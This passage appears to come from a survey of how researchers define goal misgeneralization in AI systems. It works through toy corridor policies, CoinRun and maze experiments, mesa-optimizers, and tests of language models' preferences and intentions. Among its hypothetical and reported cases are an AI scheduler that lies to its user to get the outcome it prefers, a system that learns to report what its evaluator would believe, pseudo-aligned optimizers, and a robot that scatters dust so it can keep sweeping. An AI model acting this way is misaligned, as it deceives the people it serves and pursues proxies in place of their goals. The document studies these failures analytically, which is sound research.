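Penalising low scores instead of high regret fails badly, because an adversary that looks for low scores finds mazes where no policy can reach the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, these mazes made up about 80 percent of the stored levels for most training distributions, compared with about 18 percent of the non-distinguishing levels in the ordinary supply, and the agents learned very little from them. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible score in an impossible maze is 0, so every policy has a regret of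 0.

The size of the risk from a proxy-distinguishing shift depends on facts outside the definition, as two versions of the Cheese on a Dish experiment show. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each showing the positions of one kind of object. In the main version, six grids repeat the dish's position and one gives the cheese's. When the researchers gave each object a single grid, all the methods, including standard training, became somewhat robust, even when distinguishing levels were rare. The goals and mazes were the same, so every level kept its classification, and only the learner's inclination towards one goal had changed.

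The researchers also tested individual policies in one fixed maze, placing the cheese at 122 different positions. Some policies reached the cheese at certain positions but failed at others scattered across the maze. Theorem 1 describes a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal throughout deployment, but these policies fit that description in only some levels.

### Two goals in a causal diagram

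Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the condition on the policy as part of a theorem, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes it part of the definition. The paper describes the environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are chance events, decisions and utilities, and whose arrows show what affects what. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. In the corridor, the coin's position is a chance node, the agent's walk is a decision, and the reward is a utility that depends on both.

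A distribution shift is an intervention that replaces the probabilities at one or more nodes, for example by moving the coin from 5 to −5. An agent is a rule that gives a policy for each distribution, so its policy can change when the distribution does. In one of the paper's examples, a system answers questions about the weather. If a capable system learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind", it stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of distributions, with respect to some utility, if its policy is optimal for that utility on every distribution in the set.

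Three further definitions use this one. U is the training objective and Ũ is another utility.

1. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, on every training distribution, both have exactly the same set of optimal policies.
2. Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some distribution on which every policy that is optimal for Ũ is "very suboptimal" for U.
3. An agent goal misgeneralises on new distributions if it is robustly capable with respect to U in training and robustly capable with respect to some other Ũ on the new distributions, where its policies are very suboptimal for U.

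The corridor satisfies all three conditions if training only ever puts the coin at 5. "End on the coin" and "end at 5" then have the same optimal policies in training, but when the coin is at −5, no optimal policy for "end at 5" gets the coin. Right-walker therefore goal misgeneralises. Half-blind does too, because "end at 5" describes its test behaviour perfectly and the definition does not take its mistaken belief into account. Breaker counts only if Ũ may be a goal that does not depend on where the agent ends up, which the words "some other" allow.

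Lemma 1 of the paper states that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and might produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, then it might produce one that goal misgeneralises. The proof takes an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U in training, so training might produce it. It is very suboptimal for U on at least one other distribution, since the two goals diverge substantially. Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to show that a system trained on perfectly accurate feedback may still learn to report what its evaluator would believe instead of what it believes.

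The lemma resembles Theorem 1, but their conditions differ. Ambiguity requires the two sets of optimal policies to be equal, whereas a non-distinguishing level only requires one set to contain the other. The proof of the lemma needs only the weaker condition, that every policy optimal for Ũ in training is also optimal for U. Suppose again that the designer wants the agent to end anywhere to the right of the centre, and the agent always goes to 5. Training is not ambiguous, since stopping at 1 is optimal for the designer's goal but not for the agent's, but the agent still gets a perfect training score.

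Divergence is stricter than distinguishing because it requires every optimal policy for Ũ to do badly. The maze with an unreachable corner is a distinguishing level, but it doesn't make the corner goal substantially divergent, since some optimal policies for that goal fetch the cheese.

The definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't mention ambiguity, so Ũ need not be indistinguishable from U in training. For example, a policy could walk to 5 when the coin is there, as in training, and to −3 when the coin is at −5, as in the test. In the test, the policy is optimal for "end at −3", a goal it would have failed in training. That goal is enough to meet Friedl and colleagues' definition, whereas Armstrong and colleagues require a single R′ that fits the policy in both settings.

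The lemma's weakest assumption is probably that training might produce any capable agent. Real training methods are more likely to produce some capable agents than others, as the experiment with the dish showed. Friedl and colleagues partly answer this by interpreting the assumption to mean that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either agent. Under this interpretation, the lemma describes what developers can rule out from behaviour in training, but not how often the bad outcome occurs.

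### Exact optimality and large shortfalls

Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an agent is robustly capable only if its policy is optimal, and hardly any trained agent's policy is. The CoinRun agents sometimes died or got stuck in both training and testing. They were not robustly capable with respect to the coin in training or the right-hand end in testing, so the definition excludes the standard example of goal misgeneralization.

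Suppose Right-walker slips and steps left once in every hundred steps in the corridor. In training it reaches the coin with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent of the time, and in the test it still goes to the wrong end. The failure is the same as before, but this agent meets neither capability condition. The original Right-walker also fails both conditions if 1 percent of the training coins are on the left, because its training score of 0.99 is no longer optimal. For the same reason, the definition excludes every agent in the maze experiments that failed after seeing a few distinguishing levels, even if it navigated perfectly.

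Elsewhere in the paper, Friedl and colleagues define a looser kind of capability, which requires only that an agent's regret stay below a chosen bound, but they don't use it for goal misgeneralization. The proof of Lemma 1 would not work for agents that are only nearly optimal, unless ambiguity also required the two goals to agree about nearly optimal policies. For example, suppose Ũ gives 1 for ending at 5 and 0.999 for ending at −5. With the coin at 5, U and Ũ have the same optimal policies, so training is ambiguous between them. An agent that goes to −5 is within 0.001 of the best for Ũ but gets 0 under U.

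Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for imperfect training through ε, which makes their account easier to apply to real agents. However, the policy in Theorem 1 is still exactly optimal for the proxy goal in deployment. In the maze experiments, the researchers accepted a high proxy score instead of exact optimality, but didn't set a threshold for how high it had to be.

"Very suboptimal" has the opposite problem, since Friedl and colleagues express it only with the symbol ≪ ("much less than") and give no number. The constant C is more precise, but somebody has to choose it, and that choice can change whether a shortfall counts as serious. In Cheese in the Corner, each step of delay reduces the value of the cheese by 0.1 percent. A mouse that visits the corner first and gets the cheese on its 100th step instead of its 10th loses about 0.085, which is a serious shortfall if C = 0.05 but not if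 C = 0.1.

There is also the question of what to measure the shortfall from. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the distance from the best possible result can't separate a system that helps less than it could from one that does harm. They propose two other reference points. Baseline value, V_∅, is what happens if nobody deploys the system. Orthogonal value, V_⊥, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a city in the game Minecraft turned into a random arrangement of blocks. A result V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

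V ≤ η V_⊥ + (1 − η) V_∅

At η = 0 the result is no better than having no system, and at η = 1 it is as bad as losing everything that made the starting situation good. A robot that knocks over a vase makes the result only slightly worse than having no system.

Right-walker has the highest possible regret in the test, where it scores 0. But the baseline is also 0, because nobody collects the coin if no agent is deployed, so Right-walker has done no harm. Shah and colleagues' agent that followed the anti-expert accumulated a large penalty that it could have avoided by standing still. Both policies are very suboptimal, but only the second did worse than deploying no agent. The corridor contains nothing an agent could ruin, so Marklund and colleagues' scale can't grade Right-walker any further, because it makes sense only where the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value.

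### What the designer has to know

Classifying levels as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do requires writing down both goals and working out the best policies for each. That is easy for cheese and corners. In Keys and Chests, the proxy goal weights both keys and chests, and nothing in the environment determines the weights. The researchers therefore used counts instead, classifying levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as non-distinguishing and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as distinguishing. For the proxy score they used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying, since a mouse that can open at most three chests has no use for more than three keys.

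A designer who only wants to prevent goal misgeneralization doesn't have to specify the proxy goal, because minimax regret training doesn't use it. The training requires the intended reward, access to a wide enough range of levels, and a good estimate of the best score in each. The proxy goal is still needed to tell whether an agent scores low because it pursues the wrong goal or because its capabilities fail.

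The definitions by Friedl and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues require only that some rival goal exists, so an agent can meet them before anyone has thought of the goal it is pursuing. This is useful because the failure tends to surprise people. But to show that an agent meets either definition, an investigator still has to produce a goal that fits. Friedl and colleagues' framework also requires more information about the agent than the mazes do, because it describes the agent by its policy for every distribution, and an experiment can cover only a few.

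Armstrong and colleagues tried to find the rival goal with an algorithm. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward there. A proprietary algorithm compared images from these levels with images from training and produced two candidate rewards, which matched "get the coin" and "go to the right". An agent pursuing the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 percent of test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the ordinary agent. When a person could look at one image for each candidate and pick the intended reward, the figure rose to 71.70 percent. The designer therefore had to recognise the intended goal, but didn't have to name the proxy goal in advance. However, the algorithm needed images from levels where the coin was away from the right-hand end, and the original training set contained none.

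## How do wrong preferences differ from wrong beliefs?

Definitions that compare optimal policies count Half-blind as a case of goal misgeneralization, although its only mistake is about where the coin is. To exclude Half-blind, a definition has to describe a system's preferences separately from its beliefs.

Decision theory does this with preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, summarise the standard account. They write x ≻ y if an agent prefers outcome x to outcome y, and x ∼ y if it is indifferent. Preferences are complete if one of x ≻ y, y ≻ x and x ∼ y holds for every pair, and transitive if x ≻ y and y ≻ z imply x ≻ z. If they are both, one can give each outcome a number, its utility U, so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to then picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

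Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome o if it takes action a. The utilities describe what the agent wants, and the probabilities describe what it believes. A mistake in either can produce the same bad action.

On this view, a goal is a preference ordering, and goal misgeneralization occurs when a system's ordering differs from the intended one on outcomes the system can reach after the shift. Researchers imply this definition more often than they state it. Mazeika and colleagues define preferences but not goal misgeneralization. Friedl and colleagues come closest to stating it because they distinguish an agent's subjective model from the true one, but they define goal misgeneralization using only utility functions and optimal policies.

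Shah and colleagues say that their definition requires no "desire", yet one of their hypothetical cases depends on the distinction between wrong preferences and wrong beliefs. An AI scheduler learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for Alice's meetings with friends. During the pandemic it knows that Alice prefers video calls, but it still pushes for a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. This scheduler is right about what Alice wants but prefers something else. A scheduler that hadn't heard of the pandemic might suggest the same restaurant, but it would switch to a video call as soon as Alice asked.

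The definition also needs to count a difference in preferences only if it leads the system to choose something worse by the intended ordering. Suppose Seeker always ranks the coin first but prefers cells further right among those without a coin, while its designer is indifferent among those cells. Seeker's ordering differs from the intended one on outcomes it can reach in the test, but it still gets the coin, so the difference shouldn't count.

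### When are two rewards the same goal?

A system can pursue a different reward function from the intended one without having the wrong goal, because many reward functions express the same preferences. For example, raising the coin's value from 1 to 2 changes the function, but the agent still has the same reasons to walk to the coin.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious example. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that it never changes which policies are best. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

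R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. The potential must be 0 once the episode is over.

In the corridor, take γ = 1 and let the potential be 0.2 times the cell number until the walk ends. On each of the first four steps, the agent then earns an extra 0.2 if it goes right and loses 0.2 if it goes left. On the last step the potential drops to 0, which cancels whatever the agent has gained or lost. For example, an agent walking to 5 gains 0.8 over four steps and loses it on the fifth. Every walk has the same total as before, so the best policy still goes to the coin, even though the new function appears to favour going right.

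Now suppose the designer forgets the cancellation and treats the last step like the others. Five steps right add 1 to the total reward, and five steps left subtract 1. With the coin at 5, walking right is still best. With the coin at −5, walking left to the coin gives a total of 0 and walking right gives 1, so walking away from the coin is better. This function differs from the shaped one only on the last step, but it is a proxy goal, while the shaped one has the same optimal behavior as the intended goal.

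Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave various things unaffected. Their results suggest three standards for calling two rewards the same goal:

| The two rewards must share | Changes that preserve this |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions best in every state |
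| The ranking of whole episodes | At least those in the row below, and sometimes more |
| Preferences between gambles over episodes | Multiplying by a positive number, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |

The first standard ignores everything below the best option, and the second ignores attitudes to risk. Suppose two agents both rank the coin first, cell 1 second and all other cells last, but cell 1 is worth 0.9 of a coin to one agent and 0.1 to the other. Given a choice between finishing at cell 1 for certain and an even chance of the coin, the agent that values cell 1 more chooses cell 1, and the other chooses the gamble. Only the third standard distinguishes these agents, so it fits the preference view best.

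But even the third standard depends on the environment. If the coin is always at 5, "end on the coin" and "end at 5" differ only in situations the agent can never reach, so they count as the same goal. They become different goals once the coin can move. The definition therefore has to refer to outcomes the system can reach after the shift.

A shift can also change what actions lead to. Suppose a lever drops a coin or a pebble with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for a coin and 0 for a pebble, and another does the reverse. Pulling the lever is worth 1/2 on average under both, so we can't tell which function an agent has from whether it pulls the lever. If the lever then starts dropping only pebbles, pulling it is worth 0 under the first function and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions can give every action the same expected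 value in training, yet differ by any amount for actions whose consequences have changed. Their proof assumes that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, as it does in the lever example.

### Booking the worst flight

In Shah and colleagues' flight-booking example, an assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from two of her past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of three features: the cost, the number of stops, and whether any part of the trip is at night (1 if so, 0 if not). Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes all three. The assistant searches for weights that predict her choices and settles on [1, −5, 2].

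| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list, Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| First list | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| First list | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Second list, Alice's choice | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| Second list | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Second list | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |

Alice's flight scores highest on each list under both sets of weights. Her choice was the only non-stop flight both times, so we can infer only that she minds stops a lot compared with cost and night travel. If the weight on stops is −5, the other two weights can be positive or negative.

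In Shah and colleagues' test, the learned weights select the worst available flight by Alice's standards. For example, suppose there are three non-stop flights: a day flight costing 3, a day flight costing 6 and a night flight costing 9. Alice's weights score them −3, −6 and −12, while the learned weights score them 3, 6 and 11. The two orderings agreed about stops, but when no flight has a stop, they rank the flights in opposite orders.

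The weights [−2, −10, −6] would be the same goal as Alice's, since they only double every score. Shah and colleagues mention that [0.999, −5, 2] also fits everything the assistant does. Strictly, these weights order flights differently from the learned ones. A night flight ties with a day flight that costs 2 more under the learned weights, but wins under the others. But nobody would call this a different failure, so in practice an observer has to decide how finely to distinguish goals.

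The assistant reads every feature correctly, so its mistake can only be in its preferences. A second assistant could have Alice's own weights but misread a new website that shows the discount where the old one showed the price. It would mistake the discount for the price, choose the smallest one, and might well book an expensive flight. Its designers could fix that by correcting how it reads the page, while the first assistant needs new weights.

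Shah and colleagues also use the example to illustrate their capability condition. They assume that setting the three weights by hand counts as quick tuning, so the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, with weights [1, 0, 0]. It can't choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that.

### Telling a false belief from a wrong goal

Half-blind and Right-walker have no visible weights to compare, but they behave differently when the coin is at 3: Half-blind stops on the coin, while Right-walker continues to 5. Half-blind's belief about the coin is true in this case, so the difference must come from Right-walker's preferences. An investigator who suspects a false belief should therefore look for a situation where the system's beliefs would be true and the two candidate goals would still lead to different behavior. Finding one requires some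 idea of what the system can perceive.

One such situation may not be enough. Suppose a fifth policy sees the whole corridor but wants the coin only when it is in the right half, and otherwise wants to end at 5. It behaves exactly like Half-blind wherever the coin is. Telling them apart requires changing what Half-blind knows, for example by signaling to it that the coin is at −5. Half-blind would then turn left, while the fifth policy, which already knew, would keep going right.

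Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, represent such beliefs with a subjective causal model, a diagram of what the agent thinks causes what. In an example they take from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets nervous, loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The pedestrian and the uncle are one person in the true model but two in Louis's model. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't kill him intentionally.

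### Testing for intention

Ward and colleagues define an agent as intending to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

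The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with the outcomes Y held as π would have made them]

The expectations use the agent's subjective model. If the inequality holds, π̂ would be at least as good as π once the outcomes Y were guaranteed. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. This excludes side effects like the car. In the full definition, the set of circumstances in which the outcomes are guaranteed must also be minimal.

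In training, both Half-blind and Right-walker collect the coin, but only Half-blind intends to. If Half-blind were guaranteed the coin, any other walk would be just as good for it. The same guarantee would give Right-walker no reason to accept another walk, because Right-walker would no longer end at 5. Half-blind also intends to end at 5, since Ward and colleagues count the means to an intended end as intended. Both policies therefore intend to reach that cell, so an observer has to ask about the coin to tell their intentions apart.

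Subjective models are hard to inspect in a trained network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test. The observer changes the real environment to guarantee an outcome and watches the agent. If the agent changes its behaviour, it intended the outcome. They prove that this test agrees with the subjective definition if the agent acts optimally under every such change and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better.

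Both conditions matter in the corridor. If Seeker will get the coin wherever it walks, all walks are equally good, and it may keep walking to the right out of habit. It would have a reason to change if it could stand still and each step carried a small penalty. Half-blind fails the first condition. If someone puts a coin beside it at −1, where it can't see, it will keep walking to the right, and the test will wrongly indicate that it never intended to get a coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the observer and the agent share a causal model, which rules out the kind of mistake Half-blind makes.

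Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level kept running to the end even when the coin was directly in front of it, while an agent trained with the coin in varied places changed course. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not. They concede that they didn't check combinations of outcomes, so the result shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour. The conclusion also assumes that the first agent could recognise the coin, and experiments with an invisible coin don't settle whether it could.

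Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which by the test means that it had intended its first answer to get the user help.

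The result was less clear in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the added sentence corrected a belief. Or it may have known all along, and the sentence led it to give more weight to harmlessness than to helpfulness. The responses fit both explanations, so the test can't distinguish a false belief from a change of goal here.

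### Asking models what they prefer

Another approach is to ask a system about outcomes directly. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike, and gave pairs of them to 23 language models. Each model had to say which implied state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a utility to each outcome o, with a mean μ(o) and a variance σ²(o) to allow for inconsistent answers:

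P(x ≻ y) = F( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 1/2, the model should choose the first about 84 percent of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

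Probably no one at OpenAI intended that ranking, but to call it goal misgeneralization, one would also have to know what the training feedback rewarded, as with InstructGPT. The answers may also reflect beliefs. For instance, a model might put less value on saving a patient in a rich country because it assumes the patient would have been treated anyway. Mazeika and colleagues did check how preferences combine with probabilities, and found that in more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves.

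When a model had no firm preference, it often picked the same letter whichever order the options came in. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because treating such answers as ties made the fitted utilities predict other choices much better. However, averaging over both orders would also improve the fit if the models merely tended to choose one letter. The improvement shows that this tendency can be separated from the model's ranking of the options, but not that the model uses it to express indifference.

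The same project compared a model's ordering with a stated target. The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly, using a language model to play people with profiles from US census data, and took its majority votes as the intended preferences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the assembly on 73.2 percent of test comparisons before fine-tuning and 90.6 percent afterwards. These agreement rates come close to the measured distance between two orderings that the preference definition requires. But the training and test comparisons came from the same pool of outcomes, so the 90.6 percent doesn't measure how well the new preferences would hold under a distribution shift.

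Later work questions whether answers like these amount to goals. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers reflected a single utility function, the difference between the prices of two items would equal the payment that makes the person indifferent to swapping them. They conclude that no single utility function faithfully summarises the answers. However, the models were judging somebody else's preferences, and giving consistent exact amounts is a harder test than ranking items consistently.

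Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences influence its work. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They promised each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promises.

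| Comparison | How often the first entry won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against ordinary prompt | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but promising a preferred outcome made no detectable difference, even when that outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a desire that motivates behaviour. They did not test the most advanced models, and writing quality is only one kind of behaviour. They also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

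If choice depends on both preferences and beliefs, another possible explanation is that the models wanted the outcomes but didn't believe a sponsor would fund them. The weaker entries in the harmful condition are evidence against this, since they suggest that the models gave some weight to the consequences. But the models may just have been reacting to harmful wording, as their training encourages, whether or not they believed the promise.

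## Can a goal be defined by what is represented inside the network?

When the coin is at −5, Half-blind and Right-walker take the same steps. We know that only Half-blind has the coin as its goal because we specified how both policies work. Two definitions also use internal workings to identify goals in trained networks. Under both, a system has a goal only if it represents some outcome internally and uses that representation to choose its actions.

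### The mesa-objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose among the options. A network that doesn't search therefore has no mesa-objective.

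Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on what algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that. One can still assign the cap a behavioural objective, but only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

The mesa-objective and the base objective are connected only through behaviour. Assuming that a mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues write:

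θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

A network with parameters θ uses the policy π_θ that scores highest on its mesa-objective, O_mesa. Training selects the parameters whose policy scores highest on the base objective, O_base. Since training scores only the policy, it can't select between mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour.

This is true even when the training data show what the reward is for. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the designer rewards a lit lamp. An observer could infer from the delay that the reward is for the lit lamp, not the button press. But a network whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to have the lamp lit will both press the button as often as they can, so training could produce either.

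A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not robustly on data it might later encounter in testing, deployment or further training. If the corridor policies choose their steps by search, Right-walker is pseudo-aligned, because its mesa-objective, "end at 5", agrees with the reward only while the coin is at 5. Half-blind is then robustly aligned, because its mesa-objective is the coin, wherever it is. Half-blind fails by making a mistake while pursuing the right objective, which Hubinger and colleagues explicitly distinguish from pseudo-alignment.

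"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes several ways a system can be pseudo-aligned, mostly with cleaning robots as examples. In proxy alignment, the system optimises something that is correlated with the base objective in training. For example, a robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible might scatter the dust again so that it can keep sweeping. In approximate alignment, the network can't represent the base objective exactly and learns something close to it.

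In suboptimality alignment, a system with the wrong goal behaves well because of a defect in its reasoning. Suppose a robot's goal is to minimize the amount of matter in existence, and it believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists, and then it stops, even if nothing in the room has changed. Unlike Half-blind, which fails because of a false belief, this robot succeeds because of one.

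The robot also shows that the definition of pseudo-alignment is a little too narrow. Moving dirt doesn't reduce the amount of matter, so the robot's objective disagrees with its designers' objective even in training, although its behaviour is consistent with theirs. Elsewhere Hubinger and colleagues describe a pseudo-aligned system more loosely, as one that *appears* aligned on the training data, and the robot fits that description.

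They require search because it should make behaviour in new situations more predictable. A mesa-optimizer computes its actions from its mesa-objective, so it should keep pursuing that objective after a distribution shift. However, they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

### Goals without an explicit search

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give a broader definition in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. A policy has internally-represented goals if it "consistently" chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours, and those outcomes are its goals. The paper defines goal misgeneralization itself by behaviour, as competently advancing a high-level goal other than the intended one, and uses internally-represented goals to analyse it.

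The easiest case is a system designed with separate parts. The agent PlaNet has one learned model that represents the current situation, another that predicts the results of its actions, and a third that predicts reward. At each step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, estimates the total reward and refines its plan. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

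Most agents in this literature are model-free, meaning that a single network goes from observations to actions without separate parts for prediction and evaluation. Such a network can still meet the definition if its weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) implicitly represent outcomes, predictions and plans, even if it never lists its options or stores a formula for scoring them. Ngo and his co-authors cite evidence that such representations can arise in training. In a simple car-racing game, for example, agents with model-free training learned to predict the results of their actions as a by-product. But they call it an open question how far model-free networks plan in this way.

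An endnote describes a stricter version, in which the policy must make decisions using an internal value, reward or utility function over high-level outcomes. This would be closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the paper does not adopt it because it is hard to specify what would qualify.

The word "consistently" is also open to interpretation. If it means that a policy must pursue a goal even when doing so serves no further purpose, then only ends count as goals. A looser reading would also count means, so a robot that reliably fetches its charger to keep cleaning would have the charger as a goal. The definition also allows a policy to have several goals, some intended and some not.

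### Looking inside the corridor policies

Suppose we can read and edit the corridor policies' memory. Right-walker stores a target cell, and Half-blind stores the cell where it thinks the coin is. Each considers all 32 possible walks and chooses one that ends at the stored cell. For comparison, add a policy with a fixed habit, which outputs "right" at every step and stores nothing:

| Policy | Stored cell, coin at −5 | Stored cell, coin at 3 | Result of changing the stored cell to −5 | Internal goal |
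|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-walker | 5 | 5 | Walks to −5 | End at 5 |
| Half-blind | 5 | 3 | Walks to −5 | End on the coin |
| Fixed habit | None | None | Nothing to change | None |

With the coin at −5, all three policies walk to 5, so their behaviour in that test can't show that Right-walker has the wrong goal, that Half-blind has the right one, or that the third policy has none.

Editing the stored cell doesn't distinguish a goal from a belief either. Right-walker and Half-blind both store the number 5, and both walk left if we change it to −5. We can tell them apart by watching the number as the coin moves. Right-walker's stays at 5, as we'd expect of a fixed target, but Half-blind's changes to 3 when the coin is at 3, because it records the coin's position. An investigator therefore needs to know what causes a representation to change, as well as how editing it affects behavior.

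Both definitions exclude the fixed habit because it doesn't predict outcomes or compare options, though behavioural definitions generally include it. When devices can see their position, Langosco and colleagues' formula gives the habit a 0.84 probability of being an agent, the same as Right-walker, because both take the same five steps.

There is a good argument for excluding the habit. If someone reverses the controls, so that "right" moves the agent left, and both policies receive this information, Right-walker will switch to "left" and still reach 5, but the habit will keep choosing "right" and end at −5. A wrong goal is more dangerous than a wrong habit because a system that works out how to reach an outcome can overcome obstacles that were not in its training.

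But a large enough table could give the right response to reversed controls and to everything else the policy might meet, and so behave exactly like Right-walker in every situation. It would do the same harm, yet its failure would not count as goal misgeneralization under either definition, because both exclude habits. It would also be odd to call the failure a breakdown, since the policy never gets stuck or acts at random. Whether this matters depends on whether trained networks come close to being such tables, which nobody can tell from the definitions.

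### Two proxies in one CoinRun agent

The critic is an obvious place to look for a represented goal in the CoinRun agents, because its estimates of future reward rank situations. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they checked which parts of the image most affected the estimate, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

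That fits the test with the permeable wall, where the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall but the policy always went through it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent learned two different proxies. They call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the policy learns from the critic, whose estimates were already wrong. They suggest that, because the two proxies can differ, a policy might misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

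This is a problem for treating a representation of value as the agent's goal. Someone who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, or return to it after passing through. The critic influences the policy during training, but afterwards the policy selects actions without it. The critic's ranking therefore doesn't meet the definition in Ngo et al., which requires the policy to use its predictions to select behaviour.

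It's also doubtful that the critic's error is about goals. A critic predicts reward, and in training the reward always came at the end wall, so a high estimate there could be a false belief that reward is about to arrive, like Half-blind's belief that the coin is at 5.

"Move right" describes the policy's behaviour better, but it could be a goal or a habit, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. So although CoinRun is the standard example, we don't know whether its agents have a goal in either internal sense.

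### Cheese channels in a maze network

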